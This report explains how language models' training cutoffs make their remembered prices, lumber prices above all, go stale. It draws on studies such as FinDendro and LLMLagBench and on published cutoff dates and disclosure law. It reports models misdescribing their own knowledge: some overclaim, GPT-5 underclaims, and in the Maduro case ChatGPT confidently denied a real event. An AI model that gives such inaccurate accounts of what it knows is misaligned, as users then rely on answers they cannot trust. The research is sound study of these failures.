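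The last months before a cutoff pose a different problem, because some of the text about them has not yet been written when developers collect training data. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), a working paper published by the US Federal Reserve, tested Claude Sonnet 3.5 on four American economic series. The model's errors grew over the year before its stated cutoff of April 2024, roughly doubling for most of the series, though the doubling is based on a small number of quarters. The paper suggests that developers had had less time to collect text about those months. News reports give a statistic as soon as it comes out, but books and academic papers about the same period follow months or years later.

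### More than one cutoff in the same model

Calculating perplexity requires the probability of every fragment, which many commercial services do not reveal. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tests models with questions instead. A language model drafted about 8,400 questions from news articles published between 2021 and 2025. The researchers checked these by hand and kept 1,713, roughly seven for each week, about events that nobody could have predicted reliably. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 2 against a reference answer, and its scores agreed well with those of two human raters. A statistical procedure then finds the dates when the average score changes abruptly.

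Some models have a single clear boundary. xAI's Grok-4 averaged 1.67 on events up to mid-November 2024, matching its stated cutoff of that month, and its scores then fell quickly. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell in two steps, averaging 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Its stated cutoff of January 2025 fairly describes where its knowledge stops, but doesn't show that coverage thins almost two years earlier. Refusals complicate the comparison, because a model that declines to answer scores badly even if it could have answered. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 29% of the questions in the first period and 47% in the second.

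Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such partial cutoffs correspond to separate phases of training. But in their table, eleven models from nine developers have a break dated either 19 or 26 February 2023, and nine developers are unlikely to have all ended a training phase within a week of each other. A change in the difficulty of the questions, or in the amount of news that web crawlers could collect, would better explain the coincidence. The later breaks differ between models, so they are better evidence about each model's training data.

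### Recall of economic figures

A model's effective cutoff marks where its knowledge ends, but the figures it recalls from before then may still be wrong. Crane and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 3.5, without web search, for quarterly values of US unemployment, consumer price inflation, growth in gross domestic product (GDP, the economy's total output) and growth in industrial production, going back to the 1940s. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers.

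The model was very accurate on slow-moving series. For the 2010s, its root mean squared error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large mistakes, was 0.07 percentage points for unemployment and 0.15 for inflation. The error was 1.07 for GDP growth and 2.60 for industrial production, which both fluctuate more from quarter to quarter. The model's figures followed recessions and recoveries but missed many shorter swings. Errors were larger for earlier decades, perhaps because less text about them is online. The economy was also more volatile then, so a model that smooths over short swings would make larger errors even if its recall were no worse.

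The paper also found that the model mixes different versions of the same statistic. The US government publishes a first estimate of GDP growth and revises it later. When the researchers asked for the revised figure for quarters between 1980 and 2019, the answers behaved like a mixture of 59% revised figure and 41% first estimate. When they asked for the first estimate, the mixture was 66% first estimate and 34% revised figure. If the first estimate was 2% and the revised figure 3%, the model would give about 2.6% when asked for the revised figure and about 2.3% when asked for the first estimate, and the government never published either number. Much of the training text is unclear about which version it means, so training can blend the two.

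The model may also blend neighbouring quarters. The researchers told it to use no information from after the quarter it was estimating, but its estimates were 0.16 points higher for each percentage point of unexpected growth in the next quarter. The data covered 1990 to 2024, excluding 2020. This result appears only after controlling for recent growth and forecasters' expectations, and the researchers call it preliminary.

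Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found more precise recall in a different model, GPT-4o. For dates before its stated cutoff of October 2023, it gave some closing levels of the S&P 500 share index exactly and unemployment rates correct to a tenth of a percentage point. They found no recall for later dates. The model also recalled the prices of individual shares, more accurately for prominent companies and recent periods. Crane and colleagues note that these results are better than their own and suspect that the choice of model or the wording of the questions explains the difference.

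In another test, Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and predict whether quarterly GDP growth would exceed 2.5%, which happens in about half of quarters. It was right for 97.6% of quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of those after, so the instruction made no difference. For the few quarters between its real cutoff in October 2023 and the study, it was right 40% of the time. Even with so few quarters, a fall from 98% is unlikely to be due to chance.

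Good recall can therefore look like skill at forecasting. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT's simulated forecasts for past periods were about as good as those from established methods. But when they asked it to forecast US inflation before the figures came out, the forecasts were "largely inaccurate and stale". Similarly, a correct description of the lumber boom of 2021 does not show that a chatbot can estimate this week's price.

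### Comparing what models know with what they claim to know

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested whether language models could recall facts and whether they claimed to know them. Their benchmark, FinDendro, contains 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026. Of these, 1,353 are monthly values of twelve economic series, including inflation, interest rates, exchange rates and the price of crude oil. Another 540 are month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and 333 record whether the Federal Reserve raised, lowered or kept its interest rate in a given month. The correct answer is always the value published at the time, rather than a later revision.

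In the value question, the model picks a figure from four options. For consumer price inflation in June 2023, the options were 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%, and the correct answer was 3.0%. The options are about one typical monthly change apart, so a correct choice shows that the model can place the figure to within about half that change. Choosing from a list is easier than producing a number unaided, as a chatbot must when a user asks for a price.

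The value and claim question lists each figure twice, once with a statement that the model knows it and once with a statement that the model does not know it and is guessing. By choosing one option, the model gives both a figure and a claim about whether it knows that figure.

A model could do well on the value question by choosing the option closest to last month's figure. If lumber cost US$520 last month and US$525 this month, and the options were US$40 apart, the model would pick the right one without knowing the new price. This strategy works for 47% of the numerical facts in FinDendro, so Qian and colleagues leave those facts out when they measure knowledge. Always answering "unchanged" would be right for 78% of the Federal Reserve's decisions, so they compute accuracy separately for rises, cuts and unchanged rates and average the three, which reduces that strategy's score to one third.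 After these controls, 1,340 facts remain, and guessing scores about 27%.

| Model | Correct on the 1,340 controlled facts | Claimed to know, all 2,226 facts | Correct when claiming to know | Correct when claiming not to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
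| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

GPT-5 knew far more than it claimed to know. The gap between the headline figures of 76% and 38% is slightly too large, because the two percentages cover different sets of facts. The paper's other figures imply that GPT-5 claimed to know about 45% of the 1,340 controlled facts. Some of its correct answers must also have been lucky guesses. If the model either knew a fact or guessed at random, 76% correct means it knew about 67% of them, since (0.76 − 0.27)/(1 − 0.27) = 0.67. The same correction suggests it knew nearly half of the facts it claimed not to know.

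The difference is largest for share prices, the closest thing in the benchmark to a lumber price. GPT-5 chose the right price 59% of the time but claimed to know it only 5% of the time. For example, it correctly chose US$55.51 as Intel's closing price for January 2021, but the option it selected stated that it did not know the price and was guessing. The two small Qwen models, by contrast, claimed knowledge of about 70% of the facts while scoring not far above chance.

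These claims are still somewhat informative. When the researchers compared facts from the same period, GPT-5 was 18 percentage points more accurate on those it claimed to know than on the others, and GPT-4o was 39 points more accurate. When GPT-5 claims to know a figure, a user has good reason to trust it for that past date. A statement from GPT-5 that it doesn't know is much less informative, because the guess that follows is often right.

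### Where knowledge ends and where the claims end

FinDendro also estimates the end of each model's knowledge of these facts as the last quarter in which its accuracy stays above the midpoint between chance and its accuracy for 2015 to 2020. If a model scored 60% for those years, the threshold would be 43.5%. The model's claims to know these facts end in the last quarter in which it makes them at more than half its 2015 to 2020 rate. The news column below gives the date of the last break that Pęzik and colleagues found, where they tested the same model.

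| Model | Stated cutoff | News knowledge ends | Financial knowledge ends | Claims of financial knowledge end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | not tested | third quarter of 2024 | third quarter of 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | none published | not tested | third quarter of 2024 | fourth quarter of 2024 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | first quarter of 2023 | second quarter of 2023 |
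| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | September 2023 | second quarter of 2021 | first quarter of 2023 |

Meta's Llama-3.3-70B did no better than chance on financial facts from after mid-2021, two and a half years before its stated cutoff, although its knowledge of news extended into 2023. Its responses still often claimed knowledge of financial figures up to early 2023, almost two years after the point where its accuracy fell to chance. A trader who asked it for a share price from 2022 could have received a confident answer that was no better than a random choice.

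GPT-5's three dates agree, and when the researchers asked it directly for its cutoff, it gave October 2024, only a month late. Yet it also denied knowing many facts it could identify, so a model can be right about when its knowledge ends and still misjudge which facts it has retained.

The exact quarters depend on the rule. With a lower threshold, the dates for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 move by at most one quarter, and Llama-3.3-70B's claims still extend six or seven quarters past its knowledge. But for GPT-4o the difference grows from one quarter to six, so its row is the least certain. Qian and colleagues also asked each question only once, and their controls do not rule out correct guesses made by continuing a trend.

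### What a model needs to know how old its memory is

To work out how old a remembered price is, a model needs both today's date and the price's date. The weights can't supply today's date because they don't change while the model is in use. The software has to supply it, usually in the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions and comes before the user's message. Without it, the model can only produce a likely date based on its training text, all of which predates the cutoff.

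The weights hold some information about past dates. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the transcript of a call between company managers and investors, with all names, numbers, places and dates removed. It correctly identified the company as the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the date as the first quarter of 2018. But dates learned in training are often inexact. Crane and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 3.5 could misdate the release of a government statistic by several days, so on a typical day in the past there was a good chance that it would treat at least one major unreleased figure as already published.

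Even with today's date, a model can miscalculate the age of its memory if it has the wrong cutoff. When Pęzik and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b for its cutoff, it answered September 2021. They list OpenAI's stated cutoff as July 2024 and measured a break in September 2023. When OpenAI released the model in August 2025, its memory was therefore 47 months old by its own answer, 23 months old by the measured date and 13 months old by the stated one. Grok-4's answer was also too early, by about a year.

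Pęzik and colleagues suggest that gpt-oss-120b's training may have made it too cautious about its own knowledge. The model may instead have copied the September 2021 date from web text. That was the cutoff of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and a great deal of web text probably repeats it. Copying would also explain why Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose stated cutoff is June 2024, gave September 2021 as one of its answers.

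Although gpt-oss-120b reported an early cutoff, it refused only 32% of the questions about events after its measured break. The date it gave had little connection with which questions it tried to answer. A developer can correct the date by writing the published cutoff into the system prompt, but this does not account for particular markets where the model's knowledge ends earlier.

A model can also fail more directly, by attaching the current year to old knowledge. Pęzik and colleagues discuss a model that was asked when the boxer George Foreman died and replied that he "is still alive as of 2025". He died on 21 March 2025. The reply is reasonable for a model whose training text ended before then, but "as of 2025" makes it look current. "As of 2026, framing lumber costs about $450" can mislead in the same way if the year comes from the system prompt and the price from older training text.

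Many questions also give no sign that the answer depends on the date. When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required action, it used old American thresholds without warning that they might be out of date. The European Union had adopted a lower limit in February 2024, after the model's stated cutoff. A question about import duty on Canadian lumber could likewise get an outdated answer with no warning.

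Telling a model to assume an earlier date does not change what its weights contain. Qian and colleagues told models to assume that it was the end of the month before the one in question and to answer as of that day. GPT-5's claims of prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to know more facts with the instruction than without it. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, had more success telling models to behave as if their cutoff were earlier. This instruction worked when they asked directly about information from after that cutoff, but much less well when that information was only a cause of what they asked about.

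These experiments gave models false past dates to test whether they could set aside what they know. A chatbot with an old lumber price has the opposite problem, because it lacks newer information even if it is given the correct date. Qian and colleagues did not test that case, but the results make it plausible that adding today's date would change how a chatbot describes the price, for instance by adding a warning that it may be old, without changing the number.

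### What this suggests about lumber prices

None of these studies includes a lumber price series, so what follows is inference. The closest evidence is for share prices and crude oil, which should be easier for models to recall than lumber prices because thousands of free web pages repeat their exact values. GPT-4o recalled the prices of prominent shares better than those of obscure ones, which suggests that repetition matters a great deal.

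Free web pages repeat futures prices and headline averages far more often than the detailed prices that Fastmarkets and Madison's sell to subscribers. A model probably remembers the futures peak of May 2021 because so many articles mentioned it. If asked for the price of a particular grade of 2×10, it is likely to give a figure close to the general level of lumber prices or the price of a more common board.

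When publishers update a free page by replacing last week's prices with this week's, a web crawl captures only the weeks in which the crawler visited. Training data may therefore include a few scattered weeks from the page and miss the months between.

Lumber prices also jump around, as industrial production does, so a model will probably remember the general level of a year better than the price in a given month. Claude Sonnet 3.5 mixed first estimates of GDP with revised ones, so a model could also mix different lumber measures. The average of Madison's index and the futures price from the third week of June 2026 would be about US$583, a figure neither source published.

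The effective cutoff for lumber prices is probably earlier than for general news, as it was for financial figures in Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o. Detailed lumber prices have fewer readers than share prices and appear in fewer later articles, so the period of sparse coverage before the cutoff may also last longer.

Some subscription-only prices still reach the training data because newspapers and sawmill companies' reports repeat them, and a developer could buy a licence to the full price lists. The strongest of these tests used GPT-5, a model from 2025, and some models may have improved since then. Models could turn out to recall the prices of lumber futures nearly as well as share prices, but still recall the prices of individual boards poorly.

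A test like FinDendro could settle this, and month-end futures prices would be enough to build one. At a volatility of 35% a year, lumber moves by about 8% in a typical month, so the answer choices around a price of US$600 would be roughly US$48 apart. A correct answer would show that the model recalled the price to within about US$24.

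## Telling users the cutoff date

A user who knows a model's cutoff can work out the minimum age of any price the model gives from memory. Developers publish these dates, but mostly in places that someone asking a chatbot about lumber is unlikely to see.

### Where the date appears

Developers give the most exact cutoff dates in their documentation for programmers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page for the company's most capable model, lists a cutoff of 30 April 2026 just below the maximum answer length. Developers also publish model cards or system cards, longer documents about a model's abilities, tests and known faults. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives the cutoff under "Known Limitations".

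The system prompt can also contain the cutoff and today's date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) links to the prompt the company uses on its website and in its apps. The prompts Anthropic published for its 2025 models included both dates and allowed the model to mention the cutoff when relevant.

A timber merchant who builds a price assistant on the same model doesn't get those instructions and has to write new ones. The cutoff date in them can become wrong when the model changes. On 8 October 2026, requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash began going automatically to Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google, 2026). Anyone who had written the old model's cutoff into an assistant's instructions needed to check whether it still applied.

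Finally, the chatbot can give the date in its answer, but a date the model produces from training alone can be badly wrong. In *Stealth Model Swap?* (2026), a user of OpenAI's forum reported that GPT-5.5 had given its cutoff as June 2024. The official date was 1 December 2025, according to baeseokjae's developer blog (2026). The user suspected that OpenAI had secretly swapped in another model, but a wrong self-report is a simpler explanation. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026), a consultant's guide, reports that the maintainers of the Qwen models call such self-reports unreliable because nobody trains the models to identify themselves.

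### Published cutoffs in late 2026

The table gives the stated cutoff of several recent models and the gap between that date and release. Where a developer gives only a month, the gap starts on the last day of that month. The dates for the older Fable model come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), those for the 5.5 models from Anthropic's *Models overview* and Transparency Hub, and those for the older Gemini model from Google's *Gemini models*.

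| Model | Release | Stated cutoff | Gap at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 23 July 2026 | May 2026 | 1.7 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | June 2026 | 2.1 months |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | June 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | June 2026 | 3 to 4 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 30 April 2026 | 4.1 months |
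| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | January 2026 | 4.2 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | March 2026 | 5 to 6 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | November 2025 | January 2025 | 9 to 10 months |

Even a gap of a few months matters for lumber prices. On the day GPT-6 Astra came out, a price from its cutoff date was 126 days old. At the illustrative volatility of 35% a year, prices change by about 16% on average over that time, and the old price has a 19% chance of still being within 5% of the current one.

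The gap then grows for as long as people use the model. Anthropic has promised not to retire Claude Fable 5.1 before 1 September 2027. By then, prices from its cutoff will be 14 months old and the average change will be about 30%. Upgrading doesn't always help. Claude Fable 5.2 has the same June 2026 cutoff as Fable 5.1, so a customer who switches probably won't get newer lumber prices.

### Why one model can have several dates

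Anthropic publishes two cutoff dates for some models. The training data cutoff is the date the training data ends. The reliable knowledge cutoff is the date up to which the model's knowledge is, in Anthropic's words, "most extensive and reliable". This second date accounts for the thin coverage of the last months before the training data ends.

Anthropic gives two different "knowledge cutoff" dates for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that it still listed among its main models in September 2026. Anthropic's documentation for programmers gives a reliable cutoff of February 2025, but *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, a help page for users, gives July 2025. A user who relied on the help page would therefore think that a price from the model's training data could be five months newer than the documentation suggests.

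For Claude Fable 5.1, both cutoffs are June 2026. Its training data may cover June less well than January, because much of the text about June had not been written by then. Without a test on lumber, it is best to treat the cutoff as the latest plausible date for a price the model gives from memory.

Google DeepMind instead distinguishes by subject. In its card for Gemini 3.8 Flash, it gives March 2026 as the cutoff but warns that the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains. Developers rarely admit that a single date does not apply to all of a model's knowledge. The card does not name the domains, so a user can't tell which date applies to lumber.

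On 1 December 2026, a price from the end of March 2026 would be eight months old, with an average change of 23% at the same 35% volatility. A price from the end of January 2025 would be 22 months old, with an average change of 38%. An estimate of a lumber price from this model should therefore be a range that covers both cases.

Because of European law, developers of some models also publish the latest date on which they collected any training data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives July 2026 for Claude Opus 5, which was released that month and has a reliable cutoff of May 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes some data as "collected no later than 6 August 2026", more than three months after the model's stated cutoff.

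These dates are consistent with the cutoffs because developers keep collecting material for the later stages of training, such as examples of good answers, after they have gathered most of the general text. OpenAI lists data that professionals created to represent their work and synthetic data that other models generated. It does not specify which data arrived last, but such material could date from August without including any lumber prices from that month. OpenAI's web crawler, which collects pages for training, stopped gathering data for the model in about May.

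### What the law requires

Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including the models behind the leading chatbots, to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". The summary must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. In it, the provider must "indicate the latest date when data was collected/obtained for the model training", as a month and year, and give the period in which its crawlers gathered web data.

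The provider must publish the summary on its official website, and wherever else it publicly distributes the model, by the day the model goes on the EU market, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027, according to *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, by the law firm WilmerHale. The AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026.

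Compliance was poor at first. Some months before enforcement began, ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* reported that only four providers had published summaries, all for small or open-source models. By December 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries from 28 providers. It also listed 46 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, that appeared to need a summary but for which the lab could find none. The lab may have missed some, because it describes finding summaries as the hardest part of its work. The AI Office is investigating compliance.

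In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), AI Accountability Lab also gives Anthropic's summary of its training data a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and objects that the summary identifies no individual dataset except Common Crawl, the web archive. These grades don't measure how well the summary serves someone who wants a current price. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that the duty to publish a summary is mainly meant to help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. For a lumber buyer, the more serious omission is that the summary doesn't show whether the training data included any lumber price series.

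Both companies also say that their crawlers do not get around paywalls. A crawl that ended in May or July 2026 therefore may not include the detailed, subscriber-only price lists of Random Lengths or Madison's. Anthropic says it has licensed some data commercially, but it doesn't name the sellers.

California's Assembly Bill 2013 covers developers that make a generative AI system available to the public in the state, free or paid, and anyone who substantially modifies such a system. Since 1 January 2026, they have had to post documentation about their training data on their websites. This applies to systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022. The documentation must include "the time period during which the data in the datasets were collected", with a notice if collection is continuing, and the dates when the developer first used the datasets. Systems used solely for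 security, for operating aircraft, or for national defence are exempt.

Both laws concern when the developer collected the data, not when it was written, and a recent crawl can contain old pages. Neither law requires a developer to publish the date up to which a model's knowledge is reliable, or to put any date in an answer. A user judging the age of a price should therefore count from the reliable cutoff if there is one, or otherwise from the stated cutoff, rather than from the collection date. For a price that GPT-6 Astra gives from its training data on 1 December 2026, the average change is 16% counting from 6 August and 21% counting from 30 April.

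### Whether a cutoff notice helps

That example also suggests that an imperfect date is still worth having, because a mistake of three months changes the expected error by only a few percentage points. Putting the date in a system prompt takes one line. A user who sees it can tell that a price from the model's training data is not from this week, and can decide whether an error of, say, 20% would matter. It may not matter for a rough estimate of what a garden shed will cost, but it would for a fixed-price bid on a house.

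Outsiders can also check a published cutoff, as Qian and colleagues did for GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B. A general warning that a chatbot may be wrong gives researchers no specific date to test.

But their Llama result is also the best argument against relying on the date. A notice giving the model's stated cutoff of December 2023 would have implied that its share prices for 2022 were reliable, although its financial knowledge ended in mid-2021. Ai2 warns that users in fields such as medicine often treat the stated cutoff as a safeguard.

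Users can't tell from a cutoff date, even an accurate one, whether a particular figure has changed. Suppose that in September 2026 a chatbot running on GPT-6 Astra gave April figures from memory for the US charges on Canadian lumber and the futures price, with the same cutoff notice on both answers. The 45.16% total for the charges would still have been right, but the futures price would almost certainly have been wrong. By November the charges would have been wrong too, and the notice would have been the same.

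Web search makes a fixed cutoff notice harder to interpret. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* explains that ChatGPT's search tools are on by default, but that the model doesn't use them for every question. If the chatbot finds this week's price and then adds that its knowledge ends in April, the user may wrongly discount the price. Users who have been told that the chatbot can search may also mistake an old price from its memory for a current one. OpenAI advises users to check whether the answer cites web sources, which is more informative than the cutoff date.

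Many answers combine current figures from the web with older ones from training data. A contractor who asks what Canadian lumber will cost after duty might receive a price from a page published yesterday and a duty rate from the chatbot's training data. The chatbot needs to date each number separately, because a single notice can't describe both and the total calculated from them has no single date.

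Developers therefore have good reason to publish the cutoff, since doing so is easy and tells users how recent the model's knowledge can be. But there is little reason to rely on it as the only warning, especially for a subject such as lumber, where nobody has measured how far the model's knowledge extends.

### Three ways to word a price

A chatbot can warn users that a lumber price is old through a standing disclaimer, a phrase in the answer, or a date next to the figure.

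A standing disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes, so check important information", appears with every answer, so it can't help a user tell a current price from an outdated one. It may remind people to check, but it doesn't indicate what to check or how wrong the price could be.

"As of my training data, framing lumber costs about $500 per thousand board feet" is better because it indicates that the chatbot did not look the price up, but the user still has to find out when the training data ends. For GPT-6 Astra, that could be April or August 2026, depending on which OpenAI document the user reads, and the price could be much older than either date. The past tense "cost" would also be more accurate than "costs", because the price is old.

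The most useful wording includes the figure's date: "Madison's Lumber Prices Index was US$497 per thousand board feet in the week ending 13 February 2026, and I have not checked it since." The user can check that number against a published one and estimate how far the market has probably moved. On 19 June, the figure would have been 126 days old, and with the 8% volatility estimated for Madison's index, the average change over that time is about US$19. The index had risen by US$36, to US$533, so the estimate would have been too small but still a fair guide to the risk.

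This wording is risky too, because a date makes a number look verified. Models can blend neighbouring periods and different measures, so one could attach "the week ending 13 February" to a price that Madison's never published. A chatbot should give an exact date only when it has a source for it, such as a retrieved page or a document from the user. For a remembered price, it is more honest to give a looser date: "Framing lumber was around US$500 in early 2026, as far as I remember, but I have no source for the exact figure." The user can still tell that by December the price is about ten months old, and that it isn't precise enough for a quotation.

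## How a system decides whether to search

A chatbot needs to warn that a lumber price is old only if it hasn't looked up a newer one. Most leading chatbots can search the web, but they don't do so for every question. If a chatbot skips a necessary search, the user gets an old price even though this week's was available.

### From the question to the search

Some products use a router, a separate program that reads the question first and sends it either for a quick answer from memory or to a slower process that includes a search. In others, the main model receives the question with a description of the search tool, and can generate a search request instead of an answer. The model's "decision" is the text it generates first, which depends on its training, its instructions and the wording of the question.

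OpenAI tells programmers that a model with the search tool can choose whether to use it based on the prompt. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* describes ChatGPT similarly and adds that users can select search themselves. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT search*, named stock quotes among the uses of search. But AI companies do not disclose exactly how their systems make this choice, according to the Columbia Journalism Review article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). Outsiders have to infer the rules from what the products do.

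Companies have reason not to search for every question, because searches cost money and take time. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) puts the price at US$10 per thousand searches for programmers using OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, or about one cent per question. Searching for every question would cost a service that answers a million questions a day US$10,000 a day, before the cost of processing the text that the searches return. A quick lookup adds a short wait, but OpenAI warns that a request that draws on several sources might take several minutes.

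### The Maduro answers of January 2026

On 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the technology magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen". Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, also denied the capture and suggested that such claims probably came from misinformation. According to CJR, Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior", because training data ends at a cutoff. The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a cutoff of September 2024, about sixteen months before the raid.

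The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, the Columbia University research group behind the CJR article, disagreed. On 5 January it asked ChatGPT the same question, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search. It argued that failing to search for a straightforward question about current events is a defect in a product advertised as having real-time search.

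One repeat test is weak evidence that the routing is inconsistent. By 5 January, far more web pages covered the capture, and OpenAI could have changed the routing in the meantime. *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026), an article in the Spanish newspaper Levante-EMV, reports that ChatGPT gave users the same denials for much of the first day, even when they supplied screenshots of the news, and that the answers had improved about 24 hours later. A change by the company would explain this pattern at least as well as erratic routing would.

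The other chatbots' answers are better evidence for the Tow Center's view. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake in Wired's test. Their models' training had also ended before the raid, so an early cutoff did not make a wrong answer inevitable. Wired was right that a model can't know about later events from its weights, but this doesn't explain why a product with web search relied on its model's weights. A cutoff doesn't explain the denial either, because a model with no information after September 2024 has no basis for claiming that something did not happen in January 2026.

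Perplexity's spokesperson gave Wired a different explanation, saying that the question had triggered a "likely fraud" flag. CJR interprets this to mean that something in the wording or context led the system to use less computing power on the question, so the answer may have used stale data. If so, the quality of an answer can depend on signals that the user can't see and that are unrelated to how recent the fact is. Levante-EMV suggests that the free version of ChatGPT may skip searches to save time, but it offers no test of this.

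Users noticed the Maduro error because his capture was widely reported, but few would notice if a chatbot priced framing lumber at US$480 in a week when Madison's index was US$533.

### Searching every time

A developer can avoid missed searches by making the system search for every question. For "What does framing lumber cost?", this at least gives the model a chance of finding a current price. The objections are that searching is wasteful when the model already knows the answer, and that search results can affect how it responds to questions with no single answer.

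Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, measured both. They tested nine models, with and without search, on 1,188 questions, half of which had no definite answer. The models could search up to ten times per question in a copy of Wikipedia from August 2025. To compare costs, the researchers divided the total cost of all responses by the number of correct ones. The cost of one response is

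g + 0.25x + 500n,

where g is the number of text fragments the model generates, x is the number it takes in, including search results, and n is the number of searches. An answer of 100 fragments after one search that returns 4,000 fragments would cost about 1,600 units. The same answer from memory would cost a little over 100.

With search, the models' average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of responses that correctly withheld a definite answer to unanswerable questions fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. The cost per correct response doubled, from 382 to 765 units. The first search greatly improved the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini. Its accuracy peaked at around seven searches, but the cost kept rising as the researchers allowed more.

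Some of the unanswerable questions lacked necessary details. For example, "What is the capital of Georgia?" could refer to the country or the US state. With search, correct responses to these questions fell from 27.7% to 22.0%. The lumber question has the same problem because it doesn't specify a region, species or unit, or whether the price is wholesale or retail. A system that always searches may therefore find a current price but be less likely to ask which price the user wants.

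Searching can be useful even when the facts predate a model's cutoff. Kale tested models on 783 questions about facts from before May 2024, which was earlier than any of their cutoffs. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched for 681 of them. Searching corrected 295 wrong answers and made 33 right answers wrong. Without search, the model answered only 41% of the full set correctly, so a rule against searching for facts from before the cutoff would have left many of its errors uncorrected. The same rule would work poorly for old lumber prices, which models remember imperfectly.

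### Searching on time words

A rule that takes less computation is to search when the question contains a word such as "today", "current" or "latest", or a recent year. Developers can program this rule directly, but models also seem to learn something like it.

In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested five commercial models with their developers' own search tools. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about widely known facts and 200 about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, which was after the models' cutoffs as far as they knew. One news question was which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. Every question included "not enough information" as an option. They later separated the news questions with a time word from those without one. The table leaves out two models whose searches the researchers could not detect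 reliably.

| Model | Searched for news, with a time word | Searched for news, no time word | Searched for well-known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% | 1% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% | 1% |
| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% | 0% |

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast almost never searched needlessly. When a question had no time word, though, they missed about a fifth of the searches they needed, and Mistral Small missed nearly all of them. Pathirage and Srijomkwan call their study preliminary. They ran each question once and found afterwards that the models had received different instructions. GPT-5 mini, for example, never got the others' instruction to search only for current or obscure information.

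Kale also tested four models on 288 questions whose answers had changed after the models' cutoffs, such as who currently runs a company. The current version of the paper reports tests from August 2026. GPT-5 mini had the lowest search rate, at 87.5% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest, at 93.9%, but still did not search on about one in sixteen. The paper describes the questions as using cues such as "currently" but also lists them as having no explicit time reference, so its results can't show how much the time words helped.

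"What does framing lumber cost?" has no time word, so a strict version of the rule would miss it. The present tense implies that the user wants today's price, but questions with fixed answers, such as "What does a kilogram of water weigh?", use the present tense too. Neither study tested a question about lumber prices, and this one lacks the names and events that may have led models to search when asked the news questions, so a model could miss it more often than the table suggests.

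### Searching when the model is uncertain

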